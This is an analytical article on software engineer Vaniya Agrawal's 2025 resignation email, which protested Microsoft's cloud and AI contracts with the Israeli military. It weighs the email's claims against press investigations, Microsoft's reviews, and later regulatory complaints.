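# Vaniya Agrawal's resignation email to Microsoft and its case against military AI

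## The email: how it was sent and what it says

Vaniya Agrawal is a software engineer who left Microsoft in April 2025 in protest at the company's business with the Israeli military. On Friday 4 April she interrupted Microsoft's 50th anniversary event at its headquarters in Redmond, Washington, and shortly afterwards emailed executives and thousands of colleagues to explain why. She argued that Microsoft's cloud and AI services help Israel commit genocide in Gaza, that everyone who works for the company shares responsibility, and that her colleagues should therefore act to end the contracts.

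By then the war had lasted eighteen months. It began in October 2023, when Hamas, the Palestinian group that governed Gaza, attacked southern Israel and killed about 1,200 people, and Israel responded with air strikes and a ground invasion. In *Microsoft AI CEO's remarks interrupted by pro-Palestinian protester*, a Reuters report on the anniversary event, Singh and Dastin cited Gaza health officials' count of more than 50,000 Palestinians killed. They also noted that Israel denies accusations of genocide and war crimes.

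Agrawal's time at Microsoft coincided almost exactly with the war. She joined the company in September 2023, after earning a software engineering degree at Arizona State University and spending three years at Amazon, according to American Kahani's *How Nerdy Software Engineer Vaniya Agrawal Stood Up to Microsoft Leadership* (2025), which drew on her LinkedIn profile.

Azure, the product at the centre of her complaint, is Microsoft's cloud platform. Customers rent storage, computing power and AI services from Microsoft instead of running their own data centres. In Democracy Now!'s *Microsoft Worker Fired for Israel Protest*, Agrawal described Azure as a set of tools that customers use to build their own products and to get support from Microsoft. An army can therefore use Azure to build a surveillance or targeting system that Microsoft did not write, and much of the dispute is about how responsible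 Microsoft is for what its customers build.

Agrawal became an organizer of No Azure for Apartheid, a campaign of current and former Microsoft workers. Hossam Nasr, one of its founders, told the magazine The New Arab (*Ex-Microsoft employees expose company's role in Gaza genocide*, 2025) that the campaign grew out of frustration with Microsoft's silence in the face of internal protests. He said it formally launched in May 2024 with four demands: end all sales of Azure and AI services to the Israeli military and government, disclose all ties with them, call for a permanent ceasefire, and protect employees who speak out. Microsoft fired Nasr and another organizer, Abdo Mohamed, in autumn 2024 after they held a vigil outside its headquarters for Palestinians killed in Gaza.

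### The protest and the sending of the email

Microsoft had planned the anniversary event as a showcase for Copilot, its AI assistant. Ibtihal Aboussad, an engineer in the company's AI division, interrupted first, walking towards the stage while Mustafa Suleyman, the division's head, was speaking. About two hours later Agrawal stood up during a discussion between Bill Gates, Steve Ballmer and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's three past and present chief executives. She called them hypocrites and shouted that "50,000 Palestinians in Gaza have been murdered with Microsoft technology". Gates chuckled, said "alright" and went back to the conversation, according to The Verge's *Microsoft CEOs interrupted by another employee protestor*.

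Her shouted claim goes well beyond the evidence. The 50,000 figure is the health officials' death toll for the whole war, and nobody has shown that Microsoft's technology played a part in all of those deaths. She left the number out of her email, which makes her case more carefully.

News outlets disagree about who received Agrawal's email. CNBC's *Microsoft terminates jobs of engineers who protested use of AI products* (2025) says she emailed executives. The Verge called it a mass email to employees, and its follow-up, *Microsoft fires employee protestor who called AI boss a ‘war profiteer’*, put the number of recipients in the thousands. In an introduction carried by Rediff's *Why I'm Leaving Microsoft* (2025), the campaign says the email reached both groups. The campaign is almost certainly right, because Agrawal opens with "Hi all", asks colleagues to reply in the thread and mentions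 that she has copied in the leadership.

The evidence points to Agrawal sending the email on 4 April, the day of the protest. She writes that readers may have seen her stand up "earlier today", and gives her last day as "next Friday, April 11". She also says that the Boycott, Divestment, Sanctions movement (BDS), which campaigns for economic pressure on Israel, made Microsoft a priority target "just yesterday". In an interview with Arria (2025), Nasr placed that listing on the day before the protest. Some reports give later dates for the email. American Kahani has her sending it a day after the protest, and Republic World's *Who is Vaniya Agrawal, The Engineer Who Quit Microsoft* (2025) dates it to 11 April (and the event itself to March). These later dates may come from the campaign's publication of the text on the blogging site Medium, which TheWrap's *Microsoft Fires 2 Engineers Who Protested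 Tech Company’s Israeli Military AI Contracts* dates to Sunday 6 April.

According to the campaign's introduction, Agrawal and Aboussad wrote their emails "together with our campaign" before the event, so the line about standing up "earlier today" was written before she stood up. Agrawal told Democracy Now! that the protest was a coordinated effort with many people behind it, and that the emails were meant to tell staff what Microsoft's technology does in the war, put the campaign's demands to the company, and get others to act. The account of her own change of mind is presumably hers, but the case against Microsoft is better read as the campaign's position, which she signed and acted on. This explains why her farewell note reads so much like a petition, but it has no bearing on whether the case is sound.

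### Resigned or fired?

Agrawal had already resigned when she protested. O'Brien (2025), in *Microsoft workers say they've been fired after 50th anniversary protest*, reported for the Associated Press that she had given two weeks' notice and was due to leave on 11 April, which would put her notice at around 28 March. TheWrap reported that she resigned after the protest. The Verge first reported that Microsoft dismissed her as soon as she resigned, then corrected this to say that she gave notice before the protest and the company cut her notice period short afterwards. The email therefore announced and explained a resignation that Microsoft had already received.

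Agrawal said in TRT World's *Fired Microsoft engineer* (2025) that she lost access to Microsoft's internal systems 30 minutes after the protest and then heard nothing for three days. The campaign says hundreds of colleagues responded with support before Microsoft blocked replies, forwards and reactions to both women's emails. On Monday 7 April, a manager wrote to Agrawal that Microsoft "has decided to make your resignation immediately effective today".

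The campaign announced that Microsoft had "officially fired" both protesters. A Microsoft spokesperson told TheWrap that Agrawal had resigned and that the company had let Aboussad go. Microsoft did end Agrawal's employment four days earlier than she had planned, so the two accounts conflict less than they seem to. "Fired" fits Aboussad much better, because she had not resigned and Microsoft dismissed her for "wilful misconduct". CNBC, which saw the messages to both women, quotes no such charge from the one sent to Agrawal.

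### Which text is the real one

The Verge printed the email in full, but copies of its report differ. One copy has five bullet points after the sentence that introduces Agrawal's advice to colleagues who stay, while another goes directly from that sentence to the closing lines. The bullet points are very likely genuine, since Business Today's *'Farewell and free Palestine'* (2025) quotes from two of them, and the gap looks like a formatting accident.

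Business Today also quotes a sentence that appears in neither copy, as does DT Next's *'Lethal tech for genocide'*: "I am not proud to resign—I am compelled." There is good reason to doubt that Agrawal wrote it, since Business Today quotes the rest of the email loosely. It prints "It is undeniable... Microsoft is complicit" as one statement, but the first half comes from a sentence about Azure as a "technological backbone" and the second from the next paragraph, where her word is "irrefutable". The "compelled" sentence should not be attributed to her unless it turns up in the campaign's own publication.

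### What the email says

After a short greeting the email has three parts, each with its own heading.

Under the heading "We are witnessing a genocide", Agrawal writes that she joined Microsoft just as she began to witness Israel's genocide of the Palestinians, which she dates back to 1948. She lists indiscriminate bombing, attacks on hospitals and schools, and what she calls an apartheid state, and says that the United Nations, the International Criminal Court and the International Court of Justice have all condemned them. Turning to the news of the preceding days, she writes that Israel had broken the ceasefire and had killed fifteen paramedics and rescue workers and buried them in the sand. She connects Microsoft to these events only in the last sentence, where she claims that "our labor powers this genocide".

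"We are complicit" is the longest part and contains most of the argument. Agrawal begins by saying that she had believed in Microsoft's mission to "empower every person and every organization on the planet" and its stated commitment to human rights, but was disappointed when she learned about its military work. She cites the Associated Press on a $133 million contract with Israel's Ministry of Defense, and leaked documents on Microsoft's part in two military systems, a database of potential air strike targets called the "target bank" and the registry of the Palestinian population. From these she concludes that Microsoft is "a digital weapons manufacturer", and she asks which "people" its technology empowers.

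Agrawal then turns to the reader's own role, writing that "by working for this company, we are all complicit." Complicity here means bearing responsibility for someone else's wrong by knowingly contributing to it. She writes that even people outside AI and Azure give "tacit support" through their labor, anticipating the objection that an engineer who works on, say, spreadsheets isn't involved.

In the "Call to Action", Agrawal demands that Microsoft's leadership divest from Israel and stop selling it "lethal technology". She recognizes that many of her colleagues cannot afford to leave and suggests things they can do from inside the company, beginning with the campaign's petition. She also reminds them that Microsoft's human rights statement forbids retaliation against people who raise such concerns.

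### The argument in steps

Without the rhetoric, the email's reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. Israel is committing genocide against the Palestinians and holds them under apartheid.
2. Microsoft's cloud and AI services help the Israeli military do so, by supporting mass surveillance and the selection of bombing targets.
3. A company that knowingly supplies the means for such a wrong is complicit in it.
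4. So Microsoft is complicit.
5. Everyone who works for Microsoft supports what the company does, whatever their own job is.
6. So everyone who works for Microsoft is complicit.
7. People who are complicit in a grave wrong ought to stop contributing to it or, if they cannot leave, use their position to end it.
8. So Microsoft's employees should leave, or stay and press the leadership to drop the contracts.

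Agrawal never states the general principles in steps 3 and 7, but her conclusions do not follow without them. Step 8 is slightly firmer than her wording. She calls leaving "the obvious choice for me" and does not say that everyone who can afford to resign must do so.

The opening premise claims more than the argument needs. Whether Israel's conduct amounts to genocide is a legal question as well as a moral one, and by April 2025 the International Court of Justice had issued interim orders but no judgment in South Africa's case against Israel. Human Rights Watch (2025) has found that Israeli authorities committed war crimes, crimes against humanity including apartheid and extermination, and "acts of genocide". Israel rejects the charges of genocide and war crimes. But a reader who accepts only that the Israeli military has committed serious war crimes in Gaza can still follow every later step,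 because helping with war crimes is enough to make a company complicit. Agrawal probably lost some readers by insisting on the word "genocide", though the rest of the email might have persuaded them.

Agrawal also says both that "we are all complicit" and that many employees may not know what the company sells, which is in tension with the idea that complicity requires knowledge. One way to reconcile the two statements is to say that the email, if accurate, gave its readers that knowledge. An engineer who knew nothing on Friday morning could no longer say so that evening after reading it.

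Agrawal describes Microsoft's role inconsistently. She first writes that its technology makes the Israeli military "more lethal", which would be true even if Azure only sped up work that the army could do without it. In the next sentence she calls Azure and Microsoft's AI the "technological backbone" of the whole system, which suggests that the system could not work without them. The first, weaker claim is enough for her argument and much easier to support. For both claims she relies on what journalists had published and offers no evidence from her own eighteen months at the company.

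## The contract figures and press reports the email relies on

Agrawal drew almost everything she writes about Microsoft's military work from two news investigations from early 2025. In January, +972 Magazine's *Leaked documents expose deep ties between Israeli army and Microsoft* covered the target bank and the population registry. In February, the Associated Press (AP) reported on the contract and on Azure's role in surveillance and bombing. Agrawal gets the outline of both right, but she often claims more than the journalists found.

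### The $133 million contract

Agrawal quotes the AP's description of "a $133 million contract between Microsoft and Israel's Ministry of Defense". The AP's reporters had seen a document detailing the contract's terms. The three-year contract began in 2021 and made the ministry Microsoft's second-largest military customer, after the United States.

She leaves out the dates, which change what readers can conclude from the figure. Microsoft agreed to the deal about two years before the war, so signing it can't show that the company knew how its services would be used in Gaza. The stated term also ended in 2024. Colleagues who read the email in April 2025 would naturally have assumed the contract was current, but the AP's report does not establish that a contract on those terms was in effect then.

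Sales after October 2023 are better evidence for her case. According to +972 Magazine, the ministry spent $10 million on 19,000 hours of Microsoft engineering support between October 2023 and June 2024. The American outlet Drop Site News had obtained the leaked documents and shared them with +972. Its own report, *The Israeli military is one of Microsoft's top AI customers* (Grim and Ahmed, 2025), added that another $30 million of support projects was under consideration in 2024. Grim and Ahmed concluded that the ministry's total business with Microsoft was much larger, but could not work out the figure.

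Spread evenly over three years, $133 million is about $44 million a year. Microsoft (2022) reported revenue of $198.3 billion for the year to June 2022, so the contract brought in roughly 0.022% of that, or about two hours' worth of sales. Microsoft (2026) reported revenue of $281.7 billion for the financial year in which Agrawal resigned, and $44 million would have been about 0.016% of that.

We can infer very little from a share that small about how much the services helped the army, since a cheap service can matter a great deal to the customer. Microsoft could probably give up this contract without missing the money, although the cost to its other business in Israel is harder to estimate. Microsoft also seems to value the account more than the revenue would suggest. The Associated Press found that the company classes the Israeli military as an "S500" client, entitled to top priority, and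 has at least nine employees in Israel dedicated to it.

### From an intercepted call to an air strike

For the rest of its investigation, the AP interviewed six current and former members of the Israeli army, three of them reserve intelligence officers, and 14 current and former employees of Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. Most spoke anonymously. The reporters also reviewed internal company data. Put together, their account of how the army gets from surveillance to a strike runs roughly like this:

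1. The army collects phone calls, texts and audio messages through mass surveillance.
2. It compiles this material using Azure, transcribing the speech and translating the text.
3. Intelligence officers search the results on Azure. They can look for particular terms, find a conversation between two people inside a 50-page document, or pick out people giving each other directions.
4. They cross-check what they find with the army's own targeting systems, for instance to pinpoint a location. They also check the output of those systems against the material on Azure.
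5. Officers examine the proposed target and decide whether to strike.

Israel developed the targeting systems itself. Gospel, which the army launched in early 2021, sorts through digitized intelligence and suggests targets. Lavender scores people from 0 to 100 on how likely they are to be militants, based on intelligence such as family ties and intercepted calls.

Microsoft's contribution therefore comes mostly before anyone proposes a target. If the army transcribes and translates a call on Azure, and the call then raises somebody's Lavender score, Microsoft's service has helped put that person on a list, even though Microsoft wrote no part of Lavender. This is a plausible reading of the AP's account, but the AP did not follow any particular call through all five steps, and its description of how officers use Azure comes mainly from one intelligence officer. Grim and Ahmed note that it isn't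 known exactly which companies' technology fed Lavender, and that the military later scaled the program down.

Some later news stories left out steps in this chain. DT Next, for example, reported that the AP had found Microsoft and OpenAI models in use in "an Israeli military program to select bombing targets", which makes it sound as if the models selected the targets.

The Israeli military told the AP that AI helps its analysts identify targets, but that they then examine those targets independently with high-ranking officers, weighing military advantage against collateral damage. An Arabic-speaking officer has to review any translated call used to identify a target. The military said its tools produce more targets faster, "but not at the expense of accuracy", and had often reduced civilian casualties. It declined to answer detailed questions about American products. Microsoft declined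 to comment at the time, but three months later it said a review had found "no evidence to date" that its technology had been used to target or harm people in Gaza, as Human Rights Watch noted.

The AP's sources make the checks sound less dependable. One intelligence officer described a machine translation that confused the grip on a grenade launcher with "payment", because Arabic uses the same word for both. The person verifying the translation missed the error at first, and the officer caught it only because he happened to be there. The officer also found that the system had flagged high school students as potential militants because of a spreadsheet titled "finals", which was an exam list. The AP does not say whether Microsoft made the software behind either mistake. Tal Mimran, a former reserve legal officer for the military, said that a team of up to 20 people once needed a day or more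 to approve one strike, and that the military now approves hundreds a week with AI.

The AP examined only one strike closely, a November 2023 bombing in Lebanon that hit a car and killed three girls and their grandmother. An Israeli intelligence officer said that AI had helped to pinpoint all targets in the previous three years, and had probably pinpointed a residence in this case. The military denied using AI during the strike itself and would not say whether AI had helped to select the target. The AP's account does not connect the strike to Azure specifically.

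All this gives Agrawal decent support for saying that Microsoft helps the army find targets faster, and reason to worry that speed gets the wrong people killed. She goes much further when she writes of "indiscriminate targeting and bombing of an entire indigenous Palestinian people". In the law of war, an attack is indiscriminate if the attacker does not or cannot direct it at a specific military objective. Scoring individuals and locating houses is an attempt to be specific, even if the results are bad. If the errors were common enough and the officers careless enough, the distinction would matter little, but the AP had only a handful of examples and no error rate.

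Agrawal also credits the AP with exposing Microsoft's role in "apartheid" and "genocide". The AP applies neither word to Israel's conduct; they are her descriptions of the facts it reported. Readers who trusted the AP might have taken them for its findings.

### The target bank and the population registry

In the least accurate sentence of the email, she writes that the leaked documents reveal how "Microsoft AI powers" the military's most secret projects, including its target bank and the registry of the Palestinian population.

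The documents were commercial records from Israel's Defense Ministry and files from Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary, so they mostly show who bought what. +972 Magazine found dozens of army units among Azure's customers, including Ofek, the air force unit that manages the target bank. The documents also indicate that Azure maintains the army's Rolling Stone system, which manages the population registry and the movement of Palestinians in the West Bank and Gaza.

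The evidence on the registry is fairly direct because the documents name the system. For the target bank, they name only the unit, Ofek, and +972 acknowledges that they do not specify how units used the tools. Ofek may well keep the target bank on Azure, but it might use Azure for something else. The same customer list includes the Military Advocate General's Corps, the army's legal branch, and its presence there does not show that it uses Azure to prosecute soldiers.

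"Microsoft AI" is also the wrong product. +972's reporting on Ofek and Rolling Stone concerns Azure, which includes ordinary storage and computing power. The AI services the ministry bought mainly handled language. Translation made up about half of the average monthly use in the first year of the war, and GPT-4, the OpenAI model then behind ChatGPT, about a quarter. The ministry also bought tools for transcribing speech and analysing documents. Those purchases closely fit the AP's account of intercepted calls, but they don't show that AI ran either database.

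Press reports give good reason to think that the army used Azure for more than office work. About a third of the purchases were for "air-gapped" systems, which are isolated from the internet, and +972 thought this made combat or intelligence use more likely. Two sources in Unit 8200, the military's signals intelligence unit, confirmed that military intelligence had bought Azure storage and AI services for gathering intelligence. An officer who had served in the unit said he worked with Azure employees before the war on a system for monitoring Palestinians, and that they came to an army base to discuss building it on Microsoft's cloud.

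Agrawal could have made an accurate and damaging enough case by writing that Azure maintains the army's registry system, that the unit in charge of the target bank is a customer, and that military intelligence uses Azure in its surveillance.

Agrawal quotes the phrase "sensitive and highly classified projects", but it does not appear in +972's report or in Grim and Ahmed's. The closest passages in +972's report mention "sensitive workloads" and a highly classified unit in the prime minister's office that uses Azure. She may have taken the phrase from other coverage of the same documents.

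The reporting gives some support to her claim that Azure is a "technological backbone". Colonel Racheli Dembinsky, who commands the army's computing unit, said that the ground invasion overwhelmed the army's own systems in late October 2023 and that the army turned to civilian companies for more capacity. About two weeks after the Hamas attack, Microsoft received a request, flagged as coming from Unit 8200's base, to postpone maintenance because downtime could have "a direct impact on life-saving systems".

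But Dembinsky was talking about cloud companies in general, and the logos of Google and Amazon appeared beside Microsoft's on the screen behind her. Google and Amazon hold Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply cloud services to the Israeli government and its security bodies. Microsoft bid for that contract and lost. It is one of several important suppliers, although according to the documents it handles some sensitive work that no other cloud company does.

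### How fast the army's use grew

Agrawal refers to Microsoft's "growing role" without giving a number. Both investigations measured the growth in the army's use of AI up to March 2024. The AP found that it rose nearly 200-fold, but +972 found that it rose 64-fold.

| What grew | Starting point | End point | Rise | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of Microsoft and OpenAI AI | Before the week leading up to 7 October 2023 | March 2024 | Nearly 200-fold | Associated Press |
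| Monthly use of Azure AI services | Month before the war | March 2024 | 64-fold | +972 Magazine |
| Use of GPT-4 | Before the war | Period since October 2023 | 20-fold | +972 Magazine |
| Monthly use of Azure storage | Four months before the war | First six months of the war | 60% | +972 Magazine |
| Use of Azure storage | June 2023 | April 2024 | More than 155% | Grim and Ahmed |

Different baselines probably explain much of the gap. If both teams had the same level of use for March 2024, the AP's starting figure would have to be about a third of +972's, and one period of low use before the attack could explain that. The AP's wording doesn't make clear whether its baseline was the week before the attack or some earlier period. The two teams may also have counted different services.

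Neither multiple is a good measure of how heavily the army used AI. The army had begun buying GPT-4 only in August 2023, and a new customer's use can multiply many times and still be small. Storage is a better guide to its reliance on Azure, since it was already storing a lot of data there. The AP found that the data the army held on Microsoft's servers had doubled by July 2024, to more than 13.6 petabytes, or roughly 350 times the storage needed for every book in the Library of Congress.

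### What the UN and the courts had decided

Agrawal's claim that the United Nations (UN), the International Criminal Court (ICC) and the International Court of Justice (ICJ) had all condemned Israel's conduct conflates several quite different decisions.

The ICJ hears disputes between states. South Africa brought its genocide case against Israel there in December 2023, and in January 2024 the court ordered Israel to prevent acts of genocide and to allow in humanitarian aid. It issued further orders that March and May. Joan Donoghue, the court's president at the time of the January order, later explained that the judges had found that Palestinians had a plausible right to protection from genocide and that South Africa was entitled to bring the claim. That is narrower than a finding that Israel was plausibly committing genocide, which is how many people, including Grim and Ahmed, describe the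 order.

The court came closest to upholding the apartheid charge in a separate advisory opinion in July 2024. It held that Israel's presence in the occupied Palestinian territories was unlawful and that Israel had breached a treaty article covering both racial segregation and apartheid, but it did not say which of the two it had found.

The ICC, which tries individuals, issued arrest warrants in November 2024 for Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and the former defence minister Yoav Gallant, on allegations that included murder, persecution and using starvation as a method of warfare. The warrants are not convictions, and they did not cover genocide or apartheid.

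UN investigators had gone further than either court. In October 2024, a commission of inquiry set up by the UN's Human Rights Council reported that Israel had committed war crimes and the crime against humanity of extermination through its attacks on Gaza's medical staff and facilities. In March 2025, it said the destruction of reproductive health care there involved genocidal acts. In September 2025, five months after Agrawal's email, it concluded that Israel had committed genocide. Neither the commission nor the courts have adopted her view that the genocide began in 1948. Israel denies the accusations of genocide and war crimes.

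In late 2026 the ICJ is still years from a judgment. South Africa has until November 2027 to respond to Israel's arguments, and Israel's next submission is due in May 2029, according to allAfrica's *South Africa* (2026). Frykberg (2026) reported in *Gaza genocide* that South Africa has filed a new submission about Israel's failure to comply with the court's earlier orders.

Intent is likely to be the hardest part of the case. Under the Genocide Convention, mass killing is genocide only if those responsible intended to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, at least in part. States rarely announce that intent, so judges usually have to infer it from the states' actions. The Israeli newspaper Maariv reports in *פסיקה דרמטית בהאג* ("Dramatic ruling in The Hague") that the ICJ has ruled that Myanmar committed genocide and has broadened how it examines intent. Experts told the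 paper that this might help South Africa. The Jerusalem Post's *ICJ Myanmar genocide ruling could impact Israel's Gaza case* also treats the ruling as a possible precedent. The court will still have to decide Israel's intent from the evidence about Gaza.

### The boycott listing

Agrawal's last piece of evidence is that Microsoft is "so deeply connected to the Israeli military" that the BDS movement had just made it a priority target. Aftermath's *Games Media Can't Ignore BDS Xbox Boycott* confirms that the movement announced this on Thursday 3 April.

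A BDS priority listing is a poor measure of how deep a company's military ties are, because BDS also considers where a boycott would work. Aftermath describes the movement's strategy as putting the most consumer pressure on a few selected companies through narrow, achievable actions. For Microsoft, the movement asked people to cancel Xbox Game Pass and boycott games such as Minecraft, Candy Crush and Call of Duty. A consumer boycott would have little effect on a company that sold only cloud services to governments.

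The listing Agrawal cites isn't independent of her campaign either. Abdo Mohamed and Hossam Nasr, the two organizers Microsoft fired after the 2024 vigil, "played key roles" in the decision, according to Drop Site News' *BDS calls for Boycott of Microsoft Game Pass, Minecraft, New Xbox Consoles*. Mohamed told the outlet that Microsoft's technology formed the "technological backbone of Israel's automated apartheid and genocide systems", a phrase that appears word for word in Agrawal's email. Nasr called the company "effectively a weapons manufacturer", and Agrawal calls it "a digital weapons manufacturer". Her fellow organizers had also taken their reasons for the decision largely from the same press reports her email relies on.

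## What Microsoft answered and what came out later

The email combines three claims: that Microsoft sells cloud and AI services to the Israeli military, that the military uses them for mass surveillance of Palestinians, and that it uses them to choose bombing targets. When Agrawal wrote the email, all three claims rested on leaked documents and mostly anonymous interviews. Microsoft has since confirmed the sales and cut off some services over the surveillance. Its only published finding on targeting, from May 2025, is weak.

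### The May 2025 statement

About six weeks after the protest, Microsoft (2025) confirmed that it supplied Israel's Ministry of Defense with software, professional services, Azure cloud services and Azure AI services, including language translation. The company also disclosed that in the weeks after 7 October 2023 it had given the Israeli government emergency support beyond its normal contracts to help rescue hostages. It said it had approved some requests and refused others.

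Microsoft denied the more serious charges. It had reviewed the matter internally and hired an outside firm to do more fact-finding. Together they interviewed dozens of employees and read documents, and found no evidence that anyone had used Azure or Microsoft's AI "to target or harm people" in Gaza, or that the ministry had broken the terms of service.

This should be given limited weight for several reasons. Israeli intelligence officers were the people most likely to know how an intercepted call became a target, but Microsoft would not say whether it or the outside firm had consulted the military, according to Biesecker, Burke and Mednick (2025), in *Microsoft says it provided AI to Israeli military for war*. Microsoft did not name the firm or publish its report. It also declined to answer the Associated Press's written questions about how its models helped the army sort intelligence for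 air strikes.

Microsoft also said that it cannot see what customers do with its software on their own servers, or what the ministry does on the government cloud that other companies supply, and the reviews covered neither. This gap may be large, because about a third of the ministry's purchases were for systems isolated from the internet. A review of this kind would probably have found nothing whether or not officers were using Azure to pick targets, so its result is only weak evidence that they were not.

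The finding about the terms of service is also narrower than it looks. Microsoft paraphrased the terms as forbidding uses that inflict harm on people. Biesecker and colleagues understood this to cover only harm that the law prohibits, so on their reading an army could use Azure to plan a lawful air strike and still comply. Read literally, the ban would rule out helping with any air strike.

Microsoft's best point was that militaries typically run surveillance and operations on their own software or on software from defence companies, and that it had not built any such software for the ministry. This weakens Agrawal's phrase "digital weapons manufacturer", but it doesn't contradict the AP, which never reported that Microsoft built the targeting systems.

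### Millions of recorded calls

On 6 August 2025, +972 Magazine and The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 was storing an archive of Palestinian phone calls on Azure. They drew on leaked Microsoft files and spoke to 11 people from Microsoft and Israeli military intelligence. According to the extract published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the unit had its own segregated area of Azure. The system began operating in 2022 and collected recordings of millions of mobile calls a day from Gaza and the West Bank.

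Before the move to Azure, the unit stored the calls of tens of thousands of people it considered suspects, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Cloud Used by Israel's Unit 8200 for Palestinian Surveillance*. Afterwards it could record much of the population, and people inside the unit described the capacity as "a million calls an hour". It usually kept the audio for about a month, or longer if intelligence officers needed it. With an archive like this, an officer can listen to calls a person made before anyone suspected them.

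This report supports Agrawal's case more than any other. She had cited a registry and a customer list, while the report identified a specific system for recording civilians in bulk, on a scale the unit's own servers could not handle. For this one system, "technological backbone" is a fair description. The size of the archive is less certain. The Decoder reports 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in the Netherlands, but it is unclear how much belonged to Unit 8200.

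The report also makes the contract's prewar date less important, because recording a whole population's calls is a serious wrong in peacetime too, and the system was running more than a year before the Hamas attack. The charge of complicity depends on whether Microsoft knew what it was storing. Ynet's *What is happening at Microsoft Israel?* recounts that the Guardian traced the arrangement to a 2021 meeting in Redmond between Satya Nadella and Yossi Sariel, then the unit's commander. Microsoft says that Nadella did not know what kind of data the unit planned to store.

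The new evidence about air strikes was thinner. Three Unit 8200 sources told the reporters that the archive had "helped prepare deadly airstrikes" and had shaped military operations in Gaza and the West Bank. Agrawal had less to go on in April, before people from the unit that ran the system had connected a particular Azure archive to strikes. But "helped prepare" could mean that a call identified the target, which would make Microsoft's contribution to the killing quite direct. It could also mean that officers listened to calls to find out who else was in the building, which might even have saved lives.

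### What Microsoft switched off

Microsoft responded on 15 August that its standard terms prohibited this kind of use. It hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate, with technical help from a consulting firm. On 25 September the company's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that Microsoft had "ceased and disabled" a set of services to a unit within the ministry, including some cloud storage and AI services.

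The investigators used only Microsoft's own records, such as financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. They never opened the ministry's files, because Microsoft promises its customers privacy. The records showed that the ministry was using Azure storage in the Netherlands, along with AI services, and Smith said the evidence supported "elements" of The Guardian's reporting. He did not say that Microsoft had confirmed the files' contents, the number of calls or whose calls they were.

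Still, a company is unlikely to cut off part of a major military account over a story it thinks is basically wrong. Microsoft seems to have been blunter in private than in public. Davies and Abraham (2025), in *Israel/OPT*, reported that it told Israeli officials that Unit 8200 had violated its terms by storing the surveillance data on Azure. Smith did not name the unit publicly, and the company would not tell the AP whether it was Unit 8200, according to the AP's report in SecurityWeek.

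The episode also made the May statement less reliable. Microsoft had warned then that it could not see customers' own servers or other companies' clouds, but its reviewers had also missed this archive, which was on Microsoft's cloud. Smith acknowledged that The Guardian had sources with information "we could not access". Within about four months, Microsoft had in effect abandoned its finding that there was no evidence of a breach of its terms. It has not revised its finding on targeting, which came from the same reviews.

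The cut-off did not affect most of the ministry's other business, and Smith said that Microsoft would continue to protect Israel's cybersecurity. The AP asked what would stop the military from moving its surveillance to one of its hundreds of other Azure subscriptions, and Microsoft did not answer.

An Israeli security official, speaking anonymously, told the AP that the decision would cause "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the military. The official had reason to play down the loss, but if the statement is even roughly true, it counts against Agrawal's stronger claim that the whole system depends on Microsoft. Azure made the archive possible in 2022, but by 2025 the army could apparently move it elsewhere. According to press reports at the time, the ministry planned to transfer the data to a competing cloud.

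### The end of the review

Microsoft announced the end of the inquiry on 4 June 2026. Its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* reported that Covington's factual findings had not changed since September. Microsoft still sells the ministry the same range of services it described in May 2025.

The company promised five changes:

- stricter reviews before it signs contracts related to national security
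- closer oversight of employees who hold security clearances outside the United States
- periodic checks on how its acceptable use policies apply when circumstances change, for instance in a conflict
- more guidance for employees on those policies
- more ways for employees to raise concerns, including an anonymous channel that already exists

None of these measures adds a restriction on what the Israeli military may do with Azure. Microsoft's terms already prohibited mass surveillance of civilians, so the problem had been detecting it, which is what most of the new measures address. They would probably help most when someone inside Microsoft knows what a customer is doing but is unsure whether to report it.

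In Israel, some Microsoft employees may well have known much more than the company's leadership did. Microsoft's country manager there, Alon Haimovich, left in May 2026 along with several other managers. Ynet attributed the departures to a review of the local branch's dealings with the Defense Ministry, which looked especially at whether the branch had reported reliably to headquarters. Ynet's *Microsoft changes its human rights policy* later cited people familiar with the investigation, who said that employees in Tel Aviv had "experienced conflicting loyalties" after the Hamas attack and that some of those managing projects with Unit 8200 had served in it or were still reservists. These accounts come largely from unnamed sources, and Microsoft declined to comment on the first. If they are right, it would be harder to say that executives knowingly supported the surveillance, although this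 would not clear them of failing to ask.

The June summary does not mention targeting. Microsoft neither repeated nor withdrew its May 2025 finding. In *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), a filing to the US securities regulator, Investor Advocates for Social Justice complained that the company had not explained whether the military used the surveillance data to choose targets in Gaza. Covington probably could not have found out, since it looked only at Microsoft's business records. An answer would require the army's records or testimony from officers.

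Based on the published evidence, material stored on Azure probably contributed to at least some air strikes. Israeli intelligence officers told investigators this in two separate investigations, and it would be strange for an army at war to record millions of calls a day and keep them from the people choosing targets. But the evidence does not show how many strikes were affected, how much the calls mattered to each decision, or whether those strikes were unlawful. This part of Agrawal's argument depends on some of them having been unlawful.

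### Regulators, shareholders and lawyers

Campaigners could complain about Microsoft to privacy regulators because some of the data was in Europe. In December 2025 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties complained to Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which oversees Microsoft for the European Union. According to The Irish Times' *Complaint filed against Microsoft Ireland alleging it facilitated mass processing* (2025), the council sent the regulator internal Microsoft files, and Microsoft disputed the council's claims about the company's inquiries. Al-Monitor (2025) reported that the regulator was assessing the complaint.

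The most damaging allegation is that Microsoft helped remove evidence of the surveillance from European data centres. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Helped Israel Hide Illegal Tracking, Activists Say* (2025) reports that the complainants cite Microsoft employees for this claim. If that proved true, Microsoft could hardly say that its customer had deceived it.

On 7 December 2026 the campaign group Eko and a Dutch organization, The Rights Forum, asked the Dutch regulator to act as well. Their complaint concerns Al Munasseq, an app that Palestinians must use to apply for Israeli permits to work, get medical care, pray or visit family. Permit holders must send a selfie with their phone's location switched on to prove that they have returned to the West Bank. Joop's *Israëlische apartheids-app voor Palestijnen draait op Nederlandse Microsoft-servers* reports that Amnesty International's Security Lab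 examined records from a Microsoft whistleblower and confirmed that important functions of the app run on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands.

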